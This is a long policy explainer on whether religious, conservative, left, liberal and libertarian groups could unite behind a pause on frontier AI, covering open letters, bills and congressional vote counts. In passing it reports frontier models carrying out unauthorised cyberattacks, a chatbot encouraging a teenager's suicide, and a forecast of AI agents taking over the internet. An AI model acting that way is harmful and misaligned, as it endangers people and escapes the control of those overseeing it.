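# Coalition politics for a pause on frontier AI: can alliances across ideological groups hold together?

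## What would a pause require, and why would its supporters need unlikely allies?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and the work of building their successors. The frontier moves quickly. In March 2023 it was GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that by December 2026 frontier models were solving long, many-step problems on their own and had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised.

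A pause would stop the development of more capable frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. People could keep using existing systems. Companies could agree on a pause among themselves, or a government could order one. A government-ordered pause is usually called a moratorium, the word American leaders tend to use when they reject the idea.

The best-known call for a pause came in 2023, mostly from computer scientists and technology entrepreneurs. By the autumn of 2026 the cause had drawn less likely allies. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, the nationalist who once advised President Donald Trump in the White House, spoke one after the other at a Washington assembly on 15 September. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), they showed little sign of agreeing on a remedy. Campaigners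 accept such awkward alliances because of what they are asking for and who could grant it.

### Three demands that sound alike

A time-limited pause stops the training of new frontier models for some months and then lapses unless somebody renews it. A ban on superintelligence has no end date and forbids one kind of system until developers meet certain conditions, but it still lets them build weaker or narrower systems.

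Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, but definitions differ in ways that would matter in court. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the main public calls for a halt, means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, as Hardin (2026) words it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled in September 2026 also covers any AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity", according to the definition quoted by Common Dreams. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Trump has told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". When he promises to encourage superintelligence, he may therefore mean little more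 than AI in general.

Data centres house the computers on which companies train and run AI, and people who live near them worry about electricity bills, water and farmland. These worries win votes, and in November 2026 voters restricted or banned data-centre construction in 46 of the 47 local measures decided, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. But a county that turns a data centre away does not stop anyone from training a frontier model in existing ones. A pause on training would also do little for the county, since companies would still want data centres to run the models they have. The 46 results show that many people are angry with the industry, but it would be a mistake to read them as votes for a pause.

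### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

The best-known proposal for a time-limited pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. In it, the institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

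The letter also proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm, and provide public funding for safety research.

Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean for a model that nobody had yet trained. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published days after the letter, answers that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. This is workable because an inspector can measure computation before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The FAQs also stress that the pause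 would be narrow, covering only the largest runs by a very small pool of developers and leaving other research and existing products untouched.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. The institute's own sample of prominent names is mostly professors, company founders and heads of research institutes. Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate in 2020, is one of the few politicians on it, and it includes no bishop or trade-union leader. Institute staff wrote the letter with advice from a few experts, some of whom signed it. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked for their names.

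The laboratories kept training models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and Musk now has his own frontier AI company, xAI. Harrison Dupré wrote in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that the letter "pretty much did nothing", which seems right about the laboratories' actions. The institute could point to attention from UNESCO and another group's complaint to American regulators, but neither stopped a training run.

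In October 2025 the institute tried again with a different demand and a much shorter text, the single-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

This time the institute had sought out people with followings. Hardin's list of signatories includes Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The preamble, which thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, helps explain how they could all sign. It lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties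 to national security and human extinction, and a signatory need hold only one of them. The heads of the leading companies did not sign, and Harrison Dupré notes the absence of OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Musk.

The sentence does not specify who would decide when scientists have reached consensus or how to measure public buy-in. It also sets no computation threshold, so a company could argue that its next model, however large, falls short of superintelligence. Even the signatories describe it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures, whereas the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts "want to ban it".

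### Who could order a halt

Congress has the widest reach. A federal statute could bind every developer under American jurisdiction, set penalties for violations, and outlast any one president's term.

The president could act sooner but has narrower legal authority, and the next president could undo any order. Federal agencies already control exports of AI chips, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new licensing rule for advanced chips in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. An order to stop training inside the United States would go much further, and it is doubtful that current law clearly allows the executive to issue one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, evidently see a gap in the law. Their AI Kill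 Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

States can do some of what a pause would require by setting duties for companies that do business within their borders, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress. But a developer can train its models elsewhere, and Congress can preempt the states by passing a law that stops them from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in matters such as audits and incident reporting.

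None of these authorities can bind a laboratory in China. That would require an agreement between governments. If the agreement were a formal treaty, the American president would have to negotiate it and two-thirds of the senators voting would have to consent. Sanders said in September that he hoped Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met in Washington.

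### Why the president and the speaker refuse

Executive action and a treaty both depend on Trump, and he wants neither. His main reason is China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he wanted to keep America's lead and thought that winning would help to deal with the risks. He also doubts the danger. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He has an economic motive too. According to the Associated Press, he sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market.

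Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House until the new Congress meets in January 2027, makes the same case in more conventional terms. He said on 15 September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, with "serious national security implications for every American family". He added that companies that want to slow down should do so and "don't need the government to tell them", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also rejected a transnational regulator.

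The argument about China is serious, and supporters of a halt have only a partial answer to it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. The point about time may hold for a six-month pause, but it does not apply to the 2025 statement, because a prohibition without an end date gives a rival as long as it needs to catch up. Supporters then have to rely on the claim about control, which Trump does not believe, or on a halt that also binds China.

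Trump has also turned down the joint version. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said on 26 September, just after Xi's visit, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He thus refuses to stop alone because China would catch up and refuses to work with China because the United States is ahead, which makes it hard to think of a halt he would accept.

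His position had not softened by November, when he spoke to Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, while Business Standard quotes the phrase as "robust regulation", which would also cover domestic law. The difference matters less because in both versions he also opposes "anything to control and stifle" the technology. He does concede that AI has "some bad elements" that call for care, and in September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

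### The votes

That leaves Congress, which would have to act against the president's wishes. The outgoing Republican Congress declined to pass restrictions on AI (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). In the Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027, Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44, counting independents such as Sanders who sit with them. In the House, they have 260 seats to the Republicans' 173 (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). The remaining two seats, both in Louisiana, went to runoffs on 12 December (Los Angeles Times, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount*, 2026).

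A bill needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to prevent a final vote. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each house pass it again. The following figures assume that every member is present and every Democrat votes in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
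|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 260 | 0 |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30 |

Eleven senators are a quarter of Senate Republicans, and 30 representatives are about one in six House Republicans. Democratic wins in both Louisiana runoffs would reduce the 30 to 28.

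These numbers are minimums, because each Democrat who votes against a bill raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If a tenth of House Democrats voted against a pause, its supporters would need 56 House Republicans, nearly a third of the party's members there, to override a veto. The Senate's majority could in principle abolish the filibuster. A pause could then pass the Senate without the four Republican votes, but overriding a veto would still take eleven.

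How firmly Trump would use the veto is uncertain. He said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests that he may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, assumes he will use the veto and sees an opening for light regulation. That assumption seems safer for supporters of a pause, because a president who might sign something will probably sign the mildest bill on offer. Congress could attach stronger terms to spending or defence bills that he would find hard to refuse. The Standard suggests using such bills to push the White House into talks with China on AI safety, though this would still fall far short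 of a halt.

As of early December 2026, the Democrats have not decided what they want. They plan to introduce many AI and data-centre bills in January, but Lau and colleagues describe the shape of the effort as unclear, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The Associated Press expects the Democrats to have difficulty, though sceptical Republicans may help. The Kill Switch Act has had a Republican sponsor since July but is still in committee, and it would require much less than a pause.

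No single ideological group has the votes to enact a pause. Progressives would first have to win over the rest of their own party, and even with every Democratic senator on their side they would be eleven votes short of overriding a veto. Populist conservatives who share Bannon's view belong to a minority party whose president calls the danger a hoax. To pass a pause into law while Trump is in office, supporters would have to persuade several dozen Republican legislators to vote against him. The people most likely to persuade them are pastors, broadcasters and activists with whom progressives agree on little else.

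## Why would religious, conservative, left and liberal groups support a halt?

Some prominent religious, conservative, left and liberal figures have signed calls for a halt, but many of the pastors, broadcasters and union officials who worry about AI have never asked for its development to stop. Churches, unions and policy groups mostly ask for limits on how companies use AI, or for a say in what companies build.

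The groups' reasons also affect how long a halt would have to last. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Someone who fears a loss of control could accept those terms. Someone who fears for jobs would want more, since a fully controllable superintelligence could still do everyone's work. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is sinful would never want the prohibition to end.

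### Religious groups

The Catholic Church has come closer to asking for a halt than the Southern Baptists or the Latter-day Saints. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. "Magnificent Humanity" asks for robust regulation of AI and a slowdown in its development, according to AP's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. The pope took his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who championed workers' rights as the world industrialised, and Brookings' *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026) reports that Leo XIV has implied AI is bringing a similar era of change.

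His case rests on human dignity. Catholics believe that people's worth comes from God, so no machine can assign it or take it away. *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026), in the Latter-day Saints' newspaper Church News, reports his view that AI cannot be the arbiter of value. The Vatican applies the same idea to war. America Magazine (2026), a Jesuit publication, describes Vatican conferences meant to warn about weapons that make battlefield decisions without compassion or mercy. The argument also extends to work, because Catholic social teaching treats a job as part of a person's dignity as well as a source of income.

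A slowdown is less than a pause, because companies would keep training more capable models, only more slowly. Leo has also spoken of a pause, and Wysocki (2026) points out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that he did so long before the uproar of September 2026. But when reporters asked him on 28 September what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks, he said leaders needed to sit down and talk. He said the experts' concerns were not "fake news", but that he was not in "panic mode" either. A Catholic legislator could quote him to support either a pause or only outside audits.

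Catholics who work on AI disagree about what the pope should ask for. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two Catholic specialists found the calls for a slowdown worth heeding. Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes AI products for the Church, told Religion News Service that a pope who appealed for a halt "will basically just be wasting his time", because the rivalry between the United States and China makes a pause very unlikely. Sanders has a commercial interest in AI, but many people without one share his doubt that a pause is likely given the rivalry. The Trump administration first responded by questioning whether a pope should speak on the subject at all. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said on television that he hadn't known "tech editorializing was part of the role of being pope", which America Magazine calls mockery.

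Evangelicals tend to start from the Book of Genesis, in which God makes human beings in his own image. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution. Steinhauser thinks the right's suspicion of AI comes mainly from this belief that people have a special place on earth and "are not to be superseded by anything else". Anyone who holds it has a strong reason to prohibit superintelligence.

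The same doctrine can lead to a much calmer view of AI. If only humans bear God's image, then no machine can take their place, whatever it can do, and AI is one more tool. Southern Baptists in Alabama seem to have reasoned this way. They adopted a resolution on AI at their annual meeting on 17 and 18 November 2026, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). Yaffee (2026), in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, describes the state mission board as reminding believers that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible.

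The national Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has been just as restrained. Baptist Press' *Resolutions Committee releases slate for 2026 SBC Annual Meeting* gives eleven titles and mentions AI as one of the topics, but the closest title is "the Physically Gathered Church in a Digital Age". According to Baptist Courier's *America 250, Immigration, Assisted Suicide, Disabilities Addressed in SBC Resolutions* (2026), that resolution calls the local church "an embodied assembly of baptized believers" and warns that digital technology may obscure the importance of meeting in person. Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings*, reports that Southern Baptist leaders issued a statement in the same season to guide pastors in applying AI to their ministry. None of this conflicts with a pause, which would leave existing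 systems alone, but Southern Baptists who want their denomination to ask for one still have to persuade it.

Some ministers have rejected even a slowdown. In May 2025 a group of them wrote to the White House that they did "not want to see the AI revolution slowing" and hoped to see it "accelerating responsibly". One signatory, the pastor and teacher Jeff Grenell, worries about how pastors use AI. He tells his students that it may write them an outline but never a manuscript, because a pastor who lets AI do the thinking lets the congregation down.

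The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, who signed the 2025 statement, have gone further than many of the people they hope to persuade. Moore also sees promise in AI. At a summit on AI and ethics in Athens in May 2026, he praised a speech about the technology's promise as one that could live for a century. This is consistent with signing the statement, which would prohibit only superintelligence.

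The speaker he praised was Gerrit Gong, one of the Twelve Apostles who help govern the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Gong wants AI to have a "moral compass". He asks developers to let people from many traditions test their models continually and to follow certain principles when they design an AI's persona. Researchers from four universities presented studies at the summit that found systematic religious bias in current systems. Gong said that AI would not reach its potential "until we make it as morally good as we make it powerful". Developers could do much of what he asks during a pause by retraining models no larger than today's, but he does not call for a pause. Harris Bor, a rabbi at the London School of Jewish Studies, did not call for one either. He told the summit that a few people hold AI's power but that it "could empower the many".

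Joe Allen's objection is harder to meet. He works on *War Room*, Steve Bannon's podcast, and has written a book against transhumanism, the movement to enhance or surpass human beings through technology. He told Woolf that the industry's project is "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon", because its leaders intend to copy the human mind and then make something greater, "a de facto God". Allen describes himself as a heterodox Christian, but his charge is the biblical one of idolatry, the worship of something people have made. If he is right, proving that superintelligence can be controlled would not make it permissible to build.

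### Populist conservatives

Bannon and Allen belong to the nationalist wing of Trump's movement, along with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman. Woolf describes an opposing wing of technology investors and their allies, including Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. The two sides also disagree about immigration, because technology companies rely on visas for skilled foreign workers and the nationalists want fewer of these visas.

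In the summer of 2025, Republicans fought over a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Both sides called it a moratorium, although it would have halted state laws rather than AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the Republicans who opposed it gave reasons that their wing of the party still holds.

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who had spent more than twenty years as a teacher and school counsellor, was concerned above all about children. Texas had just passed protections for them that the proposal would have undone. "We don't beta-test on our kids," she said. That September the parents of a 16-year-old boy told senators that OpenAI's chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life, and they are suing the company. Paxton wants guardrails, but she also wants Texas to remain a "light touch" state that does not get in the way of innovation. Guardrails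 fit her concern better than a pause on training new models, which would not remove the products already on sale.

In this fight, sovereignty meant the rights of states against Washington. Greene called the proposal a violation of those rights. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors told congressional leaders that they could not accept a law that took away their power to protect their citizens. In the same letter they endorsed Trump's vision of "American AI dominance", so a vote against the proposal is weak evidence of support for a halt. The sovereignty argument could even be used to oppose a halt. People who object to orders from Washington are likely to object more strongly to an international inspector, and a pause that also bound China would probably need some outside check that each country was complying.

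Bannon's own complaint was about the industry's owners. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. At that point he was defending the states' right to regulate. He later signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, the industry's main goal.

In an essay for Compact, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, explains the movement using a theory from Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who wrote *The Great Transformation*. Polanyi argued that the state created market society in England by siding with a new merchant class and overriding older rights, and that the people whose lives it upset then organised to save what they could. He called this combination of upheaval and self-protection a "double movement". Toscano sees the same pattern in the United States,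 where the federal government has taken Silicon Valley's side and parents, churches and workers are resisting. He considers their resistance a normal response to rapid change and insists that it is neither anti-innovation nor "doomer", the usual insult for people who expect AI to destroy humanity.

Toscano has a proposal for each of the three groups he thinks Trump must bring into government policy. For families, he proposes a working group across federal agencies to study how technology affects them. For believers, he proposes a council that would put the White House's faith office in regular contact with its science office, because he thinks some technology executives treat AI as a god in the making. He prefers the view of Pope Leo, whom he quotes as saying that "it will be difficult to find God in AI".

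For workers, Toscano wants a summit with the unions and a national plan for trucking. His institute found that even with trucking in decline, truckers have higher marriage rates than other blue-collar workers, so he fears that driverless lorries would make working-class men lose their families as well as their wages. These are proposals for a negotiation chaired by Trump. Toscano defends people who want to stop AI altogether against the charge of conspiracy, but he does not propose stopping it himself.

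According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, the pro-industry wing believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects today's leading companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should replace state rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a network of political committees that promotes these views.

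Populists dislike the leading AI companies, and a pause with a computing threshold might hold those companies back while smaller firms caught up. Audits and licences can instead help the largest companies, because they cost a small firm proportionately more. Competition with China is a more awkward issue for populists, since the governors who defended the states also want American dominance. Bannon's wing would have to persuade them that a halt does not mean losing to China.

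### The left

Bernie Sanders is the clearest advocate of a halt on the American left and wants a treaty to pause advanced AI. Many others on the left care more about who owns the technology and how the owners use it. In *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, McCoy (2026) accuses technology companies of imposing AI on communities, often without consent, and of gaining more profit and political power than ever since Trump's second inauguration. He treats data centres, police cameras that read licence plates, and language models as issues in a single struggle against a technology oligarchy. The writer Gil Durán told him that the industry's business model promises to make "a handful of billionaire oligarchs infinitely more powerful" than everyone else.

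McCoy then asks whether workers and communities can take control of technology and direct it to socially useful ends. He says companies now develop it for the military, policing, surveillance and exploiting workers. He also wants the movement to go beyond opposition and say what kind of society it supports. A halt could serve this programme by giving people time to organise, but it would not change who controls the companies, and a publicly controlled laboratory might one day want to train a frontier model of its own.

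Gage finds the same priority among the groups she calls AI populists, which see control of AI, rather than the technology itself, as the problem. Their supporters include workers in the AI industry, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The groups want to make the industry's money a liability in elections and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. These populists might accept a pause, but would object to one that the companies designed and supervised.

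Job losses give unions a reason to support a halt. PauseAI's *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, which links the encyclical to the campaign group's own demand for a pause, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI advances could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. An exposed job may not be lost, since an employer may use AI for part of it and keep the worker. The article also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying "there is going to be real pain".

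The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, set out its principles on AI in March 2026, when its Tech Institute added a statement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text written for signatories from across the political spectrum. The institute begins by saying that work is an essential element of human dignity, an idea familiar from Catholic teaching. It rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and says that workers must help decide when and how companies develop and deploy the technology. It also argues that AI does not replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require.

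The federation then asks federal, state and local leaders for eight things:

- stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining
- guardrails against harmful uses of AI at work
- protection of copyright and other intellectual property
- training programmes designed around workers
- a voice for workers in AI research and development
- transparency and accountability in how organisations apply AI
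- good practice by governments when they buy AI
- protection of workers' civil rights and of democracy

Most of these concern workplaces where AI has already arrived. A union can use collective bargaining to press an employer over what a system may do, whose work it changes and who gets retraining. It cannot bargain with OpenAI over the size of the next training run unless it represents people there. The demand for a voice in research and development comes closest to frontier AI, but it is a demand for participation rather than a halt. The institute supports the "spirit" of the declaration's principles and affirms their five headings, including "Keeping Humans in Charge", but does not repeat the call to prohibit superintelligence that appears under that heading.

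Other union leaders have ruled out a halt more plainly. Sean O'Brien leads the Teamsters, the lorry drivers' union that Toscano admires. He says its mission is to give workers a say in how employers introduce technology, not to stop technological change. O'Brien likes to point out that the name "Teamsters" comes from men who drove horses, and the union survived the switch to motor vehicles. His members would gain much from a ban on driverless lorries, but a pause on frontier training might not keep them off the roads.

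Another part of the left objects to the argument that drew computer scientists to the cause, that AI could lead to human extinction. These critics see such talk as a distraction from present harms, or even as advertising for the companies. Roger McNamee, a technology investor who blames the industry's excesses on decades of deference to capital, told Woolf in 2025 that a language model is a statistical process applied to historical data and that "there is no way to get to existential risks" from that. He said companies began to talk about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their product look revolutionary. McCoy is similarly suspicious of companies that tell Wall Street and the public that AI is inevitable, including Anthropic, whose chief executive has asked the industry to slow down.

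The technical claim looks less plausible now than it once did. The unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models fall far short of extinction, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a statistical process is harmless. How a system produces its output matters little if that output includes working attacks on other people's computers.

The claim that executives warn about AI for commercial gain is more convincing as an explanation of their motives than as a reason to dismiss the danger. Calling their product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may well help them raise money. But a warning can be profitable and true, and many of the professors who signed the 2023 letter had no AI product to sell. PauseAI instead cites such warnings as evidence that companies admit to the catastrophic risks they are creating.

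The complaint about distraction would still apply even if extinction were a real possibility, because it concerns where people put their effort. Congress passes few laws on technology, and campaigners who spend a year on superintelligence may do less about surveillance or sacked workers. Those who fear extinction can answer that no other reform matters if they are right, but this rarely persuades the sceptics, who do not believe the premise.

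Sceptics could still join an alliance for a pause. McNamee himself described one way mass death could come about, in which companies put everyone out of work, no new jobs appear and a revolution follows. A sceptic who fears something like this could sign a text such as the 2025 statement, which includes economic harm among its reasons. The bill from Sanders and Casar would be harder to accept, because its definition of superintelligence refers to the destruction of humanity. Critics of the industry's marketing would see that as Congress writing the companies' boasts into law.

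### Liberals

Liberals, in the American sense, want elected governments and expert agencies to restrain private power. They share much of the left's distrust of the technology companies but are usually less interested in changing who owns them. They object to the race to build more capable AI because the public never agreed to it. PauseAI likewise argues that a handful of companies are building systems they admit carry catastrophic risks, and that nobody else has a say. This argument supports a halt until the public has had its say, but it supports licensing by an elected government equally well.

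Concern for civil rights leads more directly to rules on how AI is used than to a pause. When an employer uses AI to sort job applications, or a police force uses it to identify suspects, the system may treat some groups unfairly without anyone noticing. Lawmakers can require tests for discrimination, make organizations disclose that AI was involved in a decision, and give people who are harmed a right to sue. A pause on frontier training would do none of this, and systems that discriminate today would continue to do so.

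Many liberals prefer pacing or auditing frontier AI to stopping it. Pacing means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up, and auditing means having outsiders inspect a company's models and precautions. A regulator with power over both could hold back one dangerous model while approving others. Brookings saw in Leo's stance a chance of "greater oversight", a typical liberal hope. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works with both parties, told Woolf in 2025 that he expected Congress to pass "meaningful AI safeguards". His model was the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It passed with wide support, and MacKenzie hoped to build on it one measure at a time.

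There may not be time for so patient an approach. In September 2026, AP reported, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. His company sells AI, and his forecast may be wrong. But if it is even roughly right, Congress would have to act much faster than it did on intimate images. This is the best argument liberals have for a temporary halt while the slower process of regulation gets started.

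Amodei draws a different conclusion and asks for a slower pace. Gage describes a well-funded network with a position close to Amodei's. It supports binding rules on frontier laboratories and backs candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Liberals who agree with these rules have to ask whether a company should pay for the campaign to regulate it.

In The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots*, the commentator respected Leo's call for dialogue but found it hollow that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped to launch the encyclical. The company had recently dropped a promise to pause training if its models outran its safety procedures. For liberals who had hoped that companies would pace themselves, this was a warning about voluntary commitments and a reason to prefer a law, though the law could require audits as easily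 as a halt.

Some liberals have accepted the stronger demand, including Susan Rice, who served under Obama and signed the 2025 statement. Its two conditions for ending the prohibition are close to what a liberal would ask of any risky technology, so she had to concede little. But liberals like her would have the least reason to keep the prohibition once regulators were satisfied, while Allen, and perhaps the unions, would still object.

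Other Democrats are closer to the industry. The investors' network that opposes state rules has an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and Gage counts Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida among the network's winning candidates in 2026. The AI populists worked to defeat Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and he lost. Progressives therefore cannot assume that every Democrat who votes for an audit would also vote for a pause.

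Liberals also have a reason to fear the power that a halt would require. Lieu's Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which also runs immigration enforcement, and many liberals do not trust the department under Trump. They would probably want a court or an independent agency to review its orders, even if that slowed the response to an emergency.

Few of these groups have published a list of what they would refuse, so the last column below is partly inferred from their stated aims.

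| Group | Main reasons for concern | Preferred remedy | What it would refuse or resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious groups | Human dignity, idolatry, family, the moral value of work | Leo asks for regulation and a slowdown; Southern Baptists and Latter-day Saints ask for moral limits and guidance; a few leaders back a ban on superintelligence | Machines that take the place of human judgment, worship or care; for some ministers, any general slowdown |
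| Populist conservatives | Harm to children, loss of state authority, power of technology billionaires | State laws and a voice in federal policy; Bannon backs a ban on superintelligence | A federal law that silences the states; control by an international body; losing to China |
| Left | Concentrated wealth, job loss, data centres, surveillance | Collective bargaining and public control of technology; Sanders wants a pause by treaty | A slowdown that companies run themselves; for sceptics, a law that rests on fear of extinction |
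| Liberals | Lack of public consent, civil rights, weak oversight | Binding rules, outside audits and pacing; some back a ban on superintelligence | Reliance on voluntary promises; emergency powers without independent review |

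## Can libertarians support a halt that the state enforces?

Libertarians want the state to protect people and their property from force, theft and fraud, and to do little else. A halt would require the state to do much more. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous and broadly agreed on what a working pause would involve. Governments would ban training runs above some amount of computation, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join the pause. A licensing agency might vet smaller models. Someone would also have to inspect data centres, and the penalties would have to be large enough to deter very rich companies. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill from Sanders and Casar allows up to 20 years in prison.

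Libertarians are the hardest group to recruit because they object to anyone having the powers needed to enforce a halt. Many liberals fear giving Trump these powers but might trust an independent agency with them, but campaigners cannot win libertarians over by moving the powers to another department.

### The case against

The chips that train frontier models also run weather forecasts and drug research. To confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model, an inspector has to know what the owners of large computers are using them for, and nearly all of those uses are harmless. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, objects even to the bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would freeze data-centre construction. He calls it "an outright declaration of war on computation in America" in *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), an article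 in Reason, the leading libertarian magazine.

That bill also helps explain why libertarians distrust the word "temporary". The freeze would end only after Congress had passed laws that, among other things, prevent job losses from AI, require union labour on the building sites and share the companies' wealth with the public. If Congress never agreed on sharing the wealth, the freeze would never end. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some genetic engineering. Alexander adds the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he says has prevented major accidents since 1975 by preventing new plants. He exaggerates on both counts, since utilities opened dozens of reactors after 1975 and one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. But orders for new reactors did dry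 up for decades, though high costs also contributed.

Libertarians also expect large companies to capture any regulator and turn its rules against smaller rivals. In May 2026 the Cato Institute attacked a White House proposal for government approval of advanced models before release. ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026) summarises Cato's fears as capture, censorship and the use of state power as a weapon. Bannon also fears capture. He told the September assembly in Washington that the companies were using a crisis to create "a moat, a cartel", Scripps News reported. But he wants Trump to deal with the companies by executive action, the sort of power Cato warns about.

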